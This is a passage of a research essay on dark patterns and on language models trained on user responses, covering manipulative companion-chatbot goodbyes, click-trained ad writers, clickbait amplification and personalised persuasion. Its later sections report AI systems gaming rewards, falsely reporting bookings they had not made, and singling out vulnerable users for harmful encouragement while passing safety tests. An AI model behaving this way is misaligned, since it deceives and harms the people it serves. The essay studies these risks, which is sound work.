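| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
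| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one, but not because they were enjoying themselves. In a further experiment, the bait made people much more curious, but they expected the same enjoyment as after a neutral goodbye. Anger also led people to write more, though it did not clearly keep them in the chat longer.

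The participants' replies show how little a message count reveals. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back after the manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many replied out of politeness. Others wrote things like "Are you threatening me?", which counts the same as a friendly message.

The participants said goodbye because the study told them to, and they had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. Regular users may be more attached. The Harvard Gazette reports that an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Guilt had no measurable role in keeping the participants in the chat, but it might matter more after months of daily conversation. The length of the chat made no difference to the bait's effect, but the experiment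 only compared five minutes with fifteen.

The backlash was strongest for restraint and neediness, which also made people more likely to warn others about the app and to think that its maker deserved a lawsuit. The bait was by far the most effective reply, and it produced no detectable backlash on any of these measures. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't mind enough to say they would leave. Luguri and Strahilevitz found much the same with their mild design. A company that waits for complaints will therefore probably keep its most effective tactics and drop only the crudest.

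### Making refusal harder

Dark patterns and good reminders both raise response rates, so a higher rate can't show that a design is free of manipulation. In the clinic, the planning reminder and the hidden cancel link both outperformed the plain reminder, but the hidden link produced the larger gain, and it works by keeping people from cancelling.

A sender can raise its response rate by changing what happens around a message, such as which button is larger, how many pages follow a "no", or how soon the same question returns. Checking the wording would not catch these changes, and even staff who read every text before it goes out may never tap the link to cancel.

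Hard unsubscribing can also corrupt the figures that are supposed to warn a sender about annoyance. Suppose that an app uses a score like Douyin's, r⁺ − λ r⁻, which subtracts a penalty when users switch notifications off, and sets λ at 5. On a given day 20% of its users become active because of a notification and 2% switch notifications off, so the score is

0.20 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.10.

The company then moves the switch into a submenu, and three-quarters of the people looking for it give up. The switch-off rate falls to 0.5%, and the score becomes

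0.20 − 5 × 0.005 = 0.175.

The score has risen by three-quarters, even though the notifications are just as annoying and more people who dislike them still receive them. An optimiser using this score would now send more notifications, because each one seems to drive fewer people away. A penalty for annoyance therefore protects recipients only while leaving is easy.

### Whether "dark" is a description or a verdict

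The main criticism of the term dark pattern is that it both describes and condemns a design. Someone can call a button a dark pattern, and so judge it wrong, without saying why. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) reviewed 20 papers on the subject, along with laws and regulations, and found related concerns but no consistent definition.

The boundary is also unclear. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, places many of these designs in a grey zone between legitimate persuasion and plainly illegitimate methods such as coercion and deception. Measurements of manipulation therefore depend on where the boundary is drawn. The 43% figure for political emails would be much lower if sensational subject lines counted as ordinary showmanship. Friends also say "one more thing" to each other all the time, and it is hard to object to a companion saying it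 if there really is one more thing. De Freitas and his colleagues agreed almost perfectly on which replies were manipulative, which shows that they applied their categories consistently, but not that the categories were narrow enough.

Describing a design is best kept separate from judging it. Anyone can count the taps it takes to confirm an appointment and to cancel one, without having a view on manipulation. Someone who objects to the design should then say what it harms. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar suggest several possibilities, including people's own welfare, the welfare of society and individual autonomy, each of which calls for different evidence. The clinic can check for harm to welfare by finding out how many patients missed appointments they had tried to cancel, and for harm to autonomy by asking patients whether they understood that they could say no.

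This doesn't settle every case, and probably can't. Dickinson (2023), in *Privately Policing Dark Patterns*, grants that persuasion and deception are hard to tell apart, and proposes that judges work out the boundary case by case as designs change. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust a single total that adds clickbait to forged replies, but it doesn't excuse the forged replies, which are deceptive wherever anyone draws the boundary.

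The word "knowingly" in Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition would exempt a confusing layout that an A/B test picked without anyone noticing the problem. Without that word, the definition would also cover honest mistakes, such as a form that is confusing because nobody tested it. That drawback seems acceptable, provided that "dark pattern" then describes the design without implying how much blame its maker deserves.

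## What language models learn when responses are the reward

An A/B test can only select from messages someone has already written, but a language model trained on the results can write new misleading ones, because the training changes what it tends to produce.

### How a score trains a writer

The usual method has two stages. First, the sender takes pairs of messages from past tests and trains a *reward model*, like the one at Kuaishou, to give each text a score r. Training adjusts the scores to fit the results as closely as possible, assuming that

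P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If one scores a point higher than the other, the formula gives it a 73% chance.

In the second stage, the language model writes new messages and the reward model scores them. A *reinforcement learning* algorithm then makes the language model more likely to write like the high-scoring messages and less likely to write like the low-scoring ones. This can continue for thousands of rounds without anyone receiving a message, because the reward model's scores replace real responses.

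A reward model of this kind has no access to the facts behind a message. At the invented clinic, a "last chance" text would get the same score whether it was true or false. Unless the sender adds another check, a message's truth affects training only through its effect on how people respond.

Some methods don't use a reward model but still reward whatever got the response. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the language model writes several messages, an audience picks one, and the model trains on the winner. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the model on pairs of messages, making the winning message more likely relative to the losing one.

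### Why more drafts favour the lie

Suppose that 90% of the drafts from the clinic's language model do as well as the plain reminder (620 confirmations per 1,000 patients), 8% do as well as the planning reminder (660), and 2% falsely announce a last chance (740). The clinic tests n drafts, on enough patients to be sure which is best. A false draft wins whenever there is at least one among them, which has a probability of

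1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Drafts tested | Winner is an ordinary honest text | Winner is a better honest text | Winner is false | Average confirmations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 626 |
| 5 | 59% | 31% | 10% | 644 |
| 20 | 12% | 55% | 33% | 682 |
| 100 | almost 0% | 13% | 87% | 729 |

With a handful of drafts, the clinic mostly finds better honest wording. But no honest text in this example gets more than 660 confirmations, so an average of 682 or 729 is possible only because some of the winning texts are lies. A clinic with one copywriter would rarely test a hundred versions, but a language model can write them cheaply and a reward model can rank them without sending any to patients.

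Training on the winners compounds the problem. If the clinic tests five drafts at a time and trains its model to reproduce the mix of winning drafts, about 10% of the next round's drafts will be false. The share rises to 40% after a second round and 92% after a third. Three rounds of testing five drafts at a time have the same effect as a single test of 125 drafts.

All this assumes that the lie gets more responses than the best honest text. If it doesn't, testing more drafts does no harm of this kind, and urgent wording has failed to increase responses in some real tests. But a sender that tests a hundred drafts will try many other ways to get a tap, and the harm occurs if even one manipulative draft outperforms the honest ones.

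### Facebook's ad writer

Meta has used reinforcement learning on clicks in a commercial product. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' copy. An advertiser enters text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests variations. The advertiser can edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions.

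Many advertisers had already tested several of their own texts for the same ad. From those records the team built about 7 million pairs in which the picture, title and target audience were identical and only the main text differed. Each text had at least 2,000 views. The team trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate. A version trained to predict the click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. On new pairs the reward model was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but even a signal this weak can change how a language model writes if training applies it often enough.

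The team then trained AdLlama to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β KL − α length(y),

where x is the advertiser's text and y is the new version. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different texts have moved from those of the model it started as. The length penalty is there because the model otherwise tended to write texts that were too long. The weights β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

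The KL penalty limits lying only indirectly, because it limits every kind of change and holds back clearer writing as much as lies. Leaving length aside, the ideal writer under this formula multiplies the starting probability of each text by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. If 2% of the starting model's texts are false and score two points higher than the honest ones, the false share rises to 13% with β at 1 and to 53% with β at 0.5.

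Jiang and colleagues also ran into *reward hacking*, in which training exploits the reward model's errors. After a certain point, the score kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to choose a version from before the decline. This is a sensible way to catch bad writing, but it is much less likely to catch a false claim about a shop the judges have never visited.

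For ten weeks from February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, though the true gain could plausibly be anything from just under 1% to about 13%. They also made 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests that they liked what the model wrote.

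Both models started from the same version of Llama 2, so this is good evidence that training on clicks gets more clicks from real people. It is unknown why the ads got more clicks. They may have described the offer more clearly, or promised more than the advertiser could deliver. The team used clicks as a stand-in for purchases because purchases were too rare to give a steady signal. It reported no results on purchases, the ads' honesty, or benefits to the people who clicked. All the researchers are current or former Meta employees.

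Two features of the system probably limited false claims. Advertisers, who know what they sell, chose which texts to run, though they also gain from a little exaggeration. And AdLlama learned from a single batch of old, human-written ads. The team proposes feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would introduce the compounding described in the clinic example. They also suggest using the method in public campaigns on vaccination and energy use.

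### "Shocking" headlines

Exaggeration is easier to count than dishonesty. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) looked for a better way to train language models on marketing results. A later version, *From What Works to Why It Works*, reports what happened when they used the ordinary method, direct preference optimization (DPO), on 23,437 A/B-tested headlines. The share of the model's headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% before training to 43.7% afterwards.

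The tests came from Upworthy, according to Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a set of slides on the study. Clickbait phrases in general became 10 to 25 times as common. The model also overused a few favourite words, while rarer words all but disappeared. (The remedy that the team proposes is to train the model with tested explanations of why some headlines win.)

"Shocking" presumably did well in some of Upworthy's tests, where few of the competing headlines used it. Those tests can't show what happens when the word appears in almost half of a site's headlines. Readers would probably stop noticing it, and it would often be false, since nearly half of any site's articles are unlikely to be shocking. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) similarly treats clickbait as a legitimate way of attracting interest that a writer has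 amplified out of proportion. If that is right, a sender's model can produce misleading messages even if none of its training examples are misleading.

Models trained on response rates also learn from differences that are due to chance. In an example from Sudhir, a headline about innocent people being executed got 26 clicks from 2,974 views, and another for the same article got 19 from 3,017. The slides attribute the 38% higher click rate to the wording, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in four. Over thousands of pairs, these chance differences mostly cancel out.

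Other errors don't cancel out, especially if a sender trains on its ordinary records instead of randomised tests. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, showed this using answers from a question-and-answer site for academics. Answers posted on Mondays got higher scores, apparently because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the scores. The starting model used the word "Happy" in 1.1% of its answers. A model that simply imitated the data used it in 13.7%, about one in seven, as expected. After DPO the figure was 21.2%, so the training had amplified the greeting even though it hadn't caused the higher scores.

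A meaningless greeting is harmless, but the same error can produce a false statement. Loghmani imagines a rental site where listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings because cheap places are popular. A model trained on those bookings might advertise a luxury riverside house as affordable, which would be false and might not even bring in more bookings.

People who write for attention seem to go wrong in a different way, by leaving information out. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) varied how much freelance professionals stood to gain from attracting attention to scientific findings. Those with the stronger incentive passed on significantly less information, but their texts were no less accurate. Readers who were interested enough to look for more ended up knowing more, though most didn't look. So an attention incentive need not lead to lies, at least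 among professionals with a conscience or a reputation to protect, but a check for false statements would miss what writers leave out.

### Simulated shoppers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured honesty as well as success. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 others for testing.

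GPT-4o-mini, another language model, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages. El and Zou used the majority's choices for rejection fine-tuning. They also tried a method they call text feedback, which additionally trains the model to predict the characters' thoughts.

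Training nearly always helped. In the best sales result, the trained Llama won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one, where equally good models would each win half. The 6.3% increase in sales reported in the paper's abstract is actually an *excess win rate*, the number of percentage points above 50. The simulated shoppers had to buy one of the two products, so the experiment couldn't have shown anyone buying more.

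El and Zou then had a stronger model, GPT-4o, check the messages for five kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Behaviour | Qwen: before | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
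| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates went up, but the abstract reports relative increases, which make the changes sound larger than they are. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Even that increase is doubtful, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and in two of those rounds flagged exactly 2.54% both before and after training. Most of the 14% comes from the other round, in which it flagged unusually few of the untrained model's pitches.

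The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts (17 to 49). In Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the audience liked the trained model's posts more.

The abstract also combines results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Llama's own increases in that run were 26.2% and 8.5%, so the abstract understates the rise in disinformation and overstates the rise in populism. The social media figures all come from the same run.

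A message counts as "disinformation" here if it contains a number that is missing from the source. One flagged post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, while the article's figure was "at least 78". This check would miss a false claim with no number in it, and it would flag a correct figure that the model added from its training data. The check for populism looks for charged phrases such as "take back", which are common enough in politics that about a quarter of the untrained models' statements already had them.

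When El and Zou repeated the work with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation rose again by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The results for misrepresentation and populism are therefore more reliable than the other two, though the sales figures are based on a few dozen flagged pitches at most.

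They also tested the sales pitches on people. In an online survey, 38 participants compared pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and one by Llama after training with text feedback, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, while the simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time. The close match is partly luck, since 925 answers from 38 people provide less information than 925 answers from different people. Still, training on the simulated audience probably did make the model better at persuading real people.

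The survey doesn't show that deception made the pitches more persuasive. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresent the product, only one or two of the 49 would have, and most of the advantage must have come from the others. Some of those may have exaggerated in ways the check didn't flag. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model didn't say what a watch case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning it wrote "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. Only the silicone is clearly invented. But if outright misrepresentation contributes so little to the gain, a sender could throw out every flagged pitch and keep nearly all of its extra sales.

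### Two users in a hundred

A low average rate of deception is less reassuring if the same few people get all of it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, equivalent to a thumbs up or thumbs down. They started with Llama-3-8B, which already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every case.

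In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training, it reported bookings it had not made, or tried to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings if they got it. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

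Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. Each conversation included background on the user, which for the 2% hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged those users to do harmful things and gave everyone else proper advice. It could still identify them when the background did not describe them as gullible.

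A model can learn to treat even such a small group differently because doing so increases its reward. Giving everyone sound advice pleases 98% of users, while giving everyone harmful encouragement pleases 2%. Telling the two groups apart and giving each the response it prefers pleases 100%. This earns the highest reward however small the vulnerable group is, as long as the model can recognise its members and training includes enough of them. Marketing records usually contain much more about each recipient than a few lines of background.

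Standard tests can easily miss this. On tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training, because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Extra safety training and filters on the training data helped in some settings, but in others they made the manipulation subtler or harder to detect.

The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so this is weak evidence of intent. But the result suggests that a company can't rely on the model's explanations to find out whether the model is manipulating people.

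Williams and colleagues simulated the user ratings and decided that some users would reward harm, so their experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. It seems safe to assume that there are some. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. The companion apps that pressed users to stay when they said goodbye behaved much as one would expect from this kind of training, though nobody outside those companies has established how they trained their models.

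### From simulated audiences to real people

No one seems to have directly replicated the targeting result. Williams and colleagues cited a study with real people as support, in which Wen and colleagues reported that training on human approval made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. That support is now weaker, because *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports serious faults in the study's code. Part of the experiment involved questions about long stories, but the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the answer, and the reward model did not receive the stories at all.

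The critics' adviser, Micah Carroll, had also co-led the targeting study. The critics fixed one version of the experiment by giving a newer model and its reward model enough of each story. Training then raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour went away. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They do not doubt the general danger, and write that optimising for user feedback has already led to such behaviour in real products.

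The faulty experiment is more relevant to a sender than the repaired one. A reward model without access to the story can only reward an answer for sounding right. A reward model trained on clicks always has the same limitation, because click records contain the wording of an offer and the number of people who tapped, but not whether the offer was real. Correct answers did well in the repaired experiment because the reward model could distinguish them from wrong ones. A clinic would have to give its reward model the list of free appointment slots to get the same effect.

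Nobody appears to have published a trial that trains a model on real people's responses, sends people the messages it writes and counts the false claims. The Facebook trial had real recipients but did not report on honesty. El and Zou measured honesty but trained their models on a simulated audience's responses. The headline study used real readers' clicks and found exaggeration in the model's output, which is the closest to field evidence that training on responses distorts what a model writes.

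Real recipients could make the problem smaller or larger. El and Zou point out that recipients know things a simulated audience doesn't, and may punish invented claims. But a shopper may not find out that the case isn't silicone until a week after the click. The models in these studies were also small, and all are now more than a year old. A more capable model can find better honest arguments as well as better tricks, and none of these experiments shows which would get more responses.

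Meta could answer part of the question with records it probably already has. It could take a random sample of ads from each half of its trial and check how many of the claims were true.

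## Whether personalisation and scale change the moral question

Human copywriters also exaggerate and invent deadlines, and few people regard ordinary advertising as a serious wrong. Anyone who thinks an AI system tuned on responses is worse than a good copywriter therefore needs an argument. The usual one has four steps:

1. The system adapts its messages to each person.
2. It learns from people's reactions faster than they can learn about it.
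3. It reaches millions of people at almost no cost.
4. Tactics that are harmless in a single advert therefore become objectionable.

Two legal scholars made versions of this argument before language models could write adverts. Karen Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2016) uses that term for a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating. A speed hump slows every driver in the same way, including ambulance drivers. Google Maps leaves drivers free to ignore its route, but if a driver takes another turning, it works out a new one from her position and the live traffic. A hypernudge changes what a person sees in response to that person's behaviour and to trends across the whole population, and it sends the company data that the company can reuse elsewhere.

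Ryan Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) builds on the older idea that firms profit from predictable mistakes, such as reading $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. In digital market manipulation, a firm finds and exploits the weaknesses of a particular customer. Good salespeople already assess each customer, and machines already send adverts in bulk, but Calo thinks the combination is new and calls it "the systemization of the personal". In one of his examples, a man is trying not to snack, and a doughnut shop texts him when he is least able to resist.

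### Does fitting the message to the person work?

A sender can tailor the offer to the person, for example by showing running shoes to runners. *Persuasion profiling* instead tailors the pitch. In Calo's example, a customer who follows the crowd sees a toothpaste described as a "best selling" brand, while a customer who fears missing out sees the same toothpaste offered "while supplies last".

Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* describes an early test by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues. Hundreds of people answered a questionnaire about which kinds of persuasion worked on them, then logged their snacks by text message while trying to eat fewer. Those who received texts matched to their profile reported snacking less than any other group.

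Language models make this kind of tailoring easy. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested it on appeals for cancer charities in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. They sorted people into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six short posts, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's group, and others were tailored to a quite different group. For example, an older religious conservative might see a post written for a young left-wing atheist.

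In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no clear extra money over generic ones, and posts meant for someone else raised less. The second experiment gave these results:

| Post | Average share of the bonus given to each post (AI and human writers) | Likes, AI-written posts only (−1 to 1) | Rated persuasiveness, AI-written posts only (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 11.1% | 0.65 | 4.94 |
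| Personalised | 13.7% | 0.68 | 4.93 |
| Personalised for someone else | 11.0% | 0.46 | 4.55 |

Personalised posts raised more money, although personalisation did not make the AI-written posts more persuasive to readers. Mismatching AI-written posts to the reader made them less popular, but mismatched posts raised about as much as generic ones. Personalisation raised an extra quarter of a cent per post, some of which may have come from the other charities, because all six competed for the same ten-cent bonus. AI-written posts got 13.3% of the bonus and human-written ones 10.5%, a difference about as large as the one personalisation made.

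Experiments on adverts have mostly measured what people say they would do. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write phone adverts for people high in openness to new ideas and for people prone to worry. They showed each of 400 people one advert, written by either the model or a person. Among those who saw the AI's "openness" advert, open people rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. The AI's advert for worriers appealed slightly less to worriers than to others, though that could be chance. The experiment had no generic advert, so open people may just like phone adverts more.

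Their second experiment did not personalise the adverts. In each of four pairs of adverts, 200 people chose between one made by AI and one made by a person. They preferred the AI's advert 59.1% of the time. Its advantage was largest for appeals to authority (63.0%) and disappeared for appeals to scarcity (51.5%), which many people distrusted regardless of who made them. Neither experiment measured whether people bought a phone.

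Other results conflict. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation did not make a chatbot more persuasive, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies that found little benefit over strong generic text. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues as evidence that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But Meguellati and colleagues describe that experiment as comparing GPT-4 with human debaters, so some of the advantage may come from the AI rather than from the personal data.

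Companies have also measured how personalisation affects behaviour outside the laboratory. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (Abboud, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes software that chose the timing, content and frequency of notifications for each user of an app for rides and food delivery. Over three weeks, among 6.4 million users, the share who ordered or opened an account rose by 0.07 to 0.48 percentage points, depending on the product. The researchers work for Aampe, which makes the software. Users received the personalised notifications in addition to the ordinary ones, so some of the gain may come from sending more messages.

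A well-targeted message can therefore do somewhat better than a good generic one, but the advantage from tailoring the wording is small and unreliable. The donation and advert experiments used models much less capable than today's, which may be better at tailoring.

### Who learns faster

A sender that texts 50 million customers once gets 50 million results, while a customer who gets one text a week from a shop sees only 52 a year. The customer also cannot see which other versions the sender tried, or why she got hers. Privacy policies are little help, because reading every policy a person accepts online would take 244 hours a year, according to an estimate Yeung cites.

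But this speed comes from pooling data from many people, and learning about one person is much slower. Suppose a customer buys after 3% of friendly messages and 4% of urgent ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from her purchases alone, a shop would have to send her about 5,300 messages of each kind, which would take more than 14 years at one of each a day. If she clicked on 20% of the friendly messages and 30% of the urgent ones, about 290 of each would give the shop the same chance of detecting the difference in clicks. So a sender that wants to adapt to individuals has another reason to optimise for clicks, even if they are worth little to the customer.

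Real systems get round the problem by using data from similar users. The software that Abboud and colleagues describe does this when it has no data on how someone responds to a type of message. In practice, a system that "adapts to each person" is often adapting to people like that person. A conversation or a questionnaire can reveal more about an individual, which makes chatbots a more serious case than notifications.

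Recipients learn too. In the eleven-month delivery-app trial, the company's marketers stopped supplying new material after four months. The system kept learning, but Jeunen and colleagues report that its advantage levelled off and was declining by the end. One plausible explanation is that people got used to the messages. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports a test of generative AI in an online retailer's push messages. Sales rose by 7.5% among customers with few past purchases and did not clearly change among those with many. Regular customers may have learned to ignore such messages, or they may have already intended to buy.

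People can get used to a sender's style without discovering what the sender knows about them. The second step of the argument is therefore right about the imbalance in information, but software can't find one person's weak spot as quickly as that step implies.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best test of covert persuasion by a chatbot comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and let people use it for four weeks, long enough to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of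 them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1, possibly chance | 21 |

These are changes in stated opinion, and nobody voted on anything.

The covert chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. After five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to every group's version. Even then, 40% of the covert chatbot's users never encountered it. When the chatbot did raise basic income, its sentences on the subject totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings got more than twice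 as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views did not change any more.

Some users noticed, and on average those with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as everyone else. The researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so their message counts are weak evidence of whether customers would leave.

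The results carry over only partly to messages. A chatbot has to wait for a suitable subject, while a sender can raise any subject at any time and so would have much less trouble reaching people. A few sentences would still rarely change a considered opinion, but getting someone to tap a link is easier. The chatbot also followed a fixed instruction and didn't learn from reactions, so the experiment tested secrecy and persistence but not optimisation.

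It does weaken the common fear that secrecy generally makes persuasion more powerful. Yeung quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark", but here the open argument was ten times as effective as the hidden one. Bovens may still be right about nudges that rely on inattention.

### Fifty million messages

Even a tiny effect adds up over a long enough list. Suppose a company sends one extra notification to 50 million customers and 0.2% more of them buy something, a gain within the range that Abboud and colleagues found. Suppose also that the notification has an annoyance cost of one cent per recipient. Then

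0.002 × 50,000,000 = 100,000 extra purchases, and

$0.01 × 50,000,000 = $500,000 of annoyance.

Each extra buyer has to gain $5 on average for customers as a whole to break even, or $50 if annoyance costs ten cents. The company makes $300,000 at $3 profit per purchase and bears none of the cost of the annoyance.

With 50,000 customers, there would be 100 extra purchases and $500 of annoyance, so each buyer would still have to gain $5. The length of the list doesn't affect whether the message is worth sending. Yeung finds Facebook's power more troubling than a speed hump's partly because one change can affect millions of people at once. That is a good reason to examine Facebook first, but it doesn't show that any one user has a stronger complaint.

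Low cost matters more than scale. If the company had to mail its reminder at 50 cents a letter, it would spend $25 million to make $300,000, so it would write only to the few people likely to buy. Postage didn't depend on how annoying a message was, but it protected people from messages that had very little chance of success. Notifications cost almost nothing to send, so people no longer have that protection.

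Personalisation also makes bad messages harder to catch. A false claim in a newspaper advert reaches the advertiser's rivals and some journalists as well as its customers. If software words the claim differently for each person, perhaps nobody who could check it will see it. Deceptive Design adds that an AI system can respond differently to identical inputs, so even the company may struggle to explain what it showed to whom. A copywriter's advert has an author and a fixed text, which makes it much easier to hold someone responsible.

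### Small effects and spared recipients

One reply is that influence that barely works can't wrong many people. This is partly right for open pressure, because there is little to object to in a slightly pushy message that changes almost nobody's behaviour and irritates almost nobody.

The reply is weaker for deception, because a response rate doesn't count people who believed the message but didn't act on it. Suppose the extra notification falsely announces that a sale ends tonight, and one recipient in five believes it. The company sees 100,000 extra purchases, but it has misled 10 million people. Most of them lose nothing, so the harm may be small, but the company has still deceived them.

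A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, as with the chatbots that learned to single out the most suggestible 2% of simulated users.

A better reply is that personalisation can reduce the burden on recipients. If the company could identify 10 million customers who would account for all the extra purchases, and leave the other 40 million alone, the annoyance would fall from $500,000 to $100,000. Each buyer would then have to gain only $1 to offset it. Targeting the home energy reports at the right households had a similar benefit. A copywriter with one text for everyone can't target messages this way, so the comparison sometimes favours AI.

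Calo accepts that firms often personalise to help their customers, and wants regulators and courts to step in only where the firm's interests and the customer's clearly diverge. A hospital that searches patient records for dangerous combinations of drugs shares its patients' interests, while a florist that raises its price because a customer has just quarrelled with his wife is acting against his. The texts that helped people snack less and the doughnut shop's text show that the same technique can serve the recipient's interests or work against them.

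This test is more useful than asking whether a message is personalised, but it is hard to apply to a whole company, because a company's interests match a customer's when she is glad she bought something and diverge when she regrets it. It makes more sense to apply the test to each tactic, by asking whether the tactic would still be profitable if customers bought only what they would later be glad they bought.

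### Many senders, one inbox

Senders compete for the same person's attention, though the discussion so far has treated each one separately. Jeunen and colleagues list research on optimising messages at Duolingo, LinkedIn, Meta, Netflix, Pinterest and several other companies, and one person may use most of their services.

Suppose ten apps each send a person one notification a day. If one app adds a second, it gets 10 more taps a month, but the extra clutter reduces every app's taps by 2, including its own. The app still gains 8 taps, so adding the notification is sensible. If all ten do the same, each gains 10 taps and loses 20. Every app is then worse off and the person gets twice as many notifications, even though each company made a reasonable decision based on its own figures.

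Competition similarly discourages honesty. Calo cites the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argue that if some firms exploit customers' mistakes, competition may drive those that refuse out of the market. Customers can slow this by rewarding honest firms, but only if they can tell which firms are honest.

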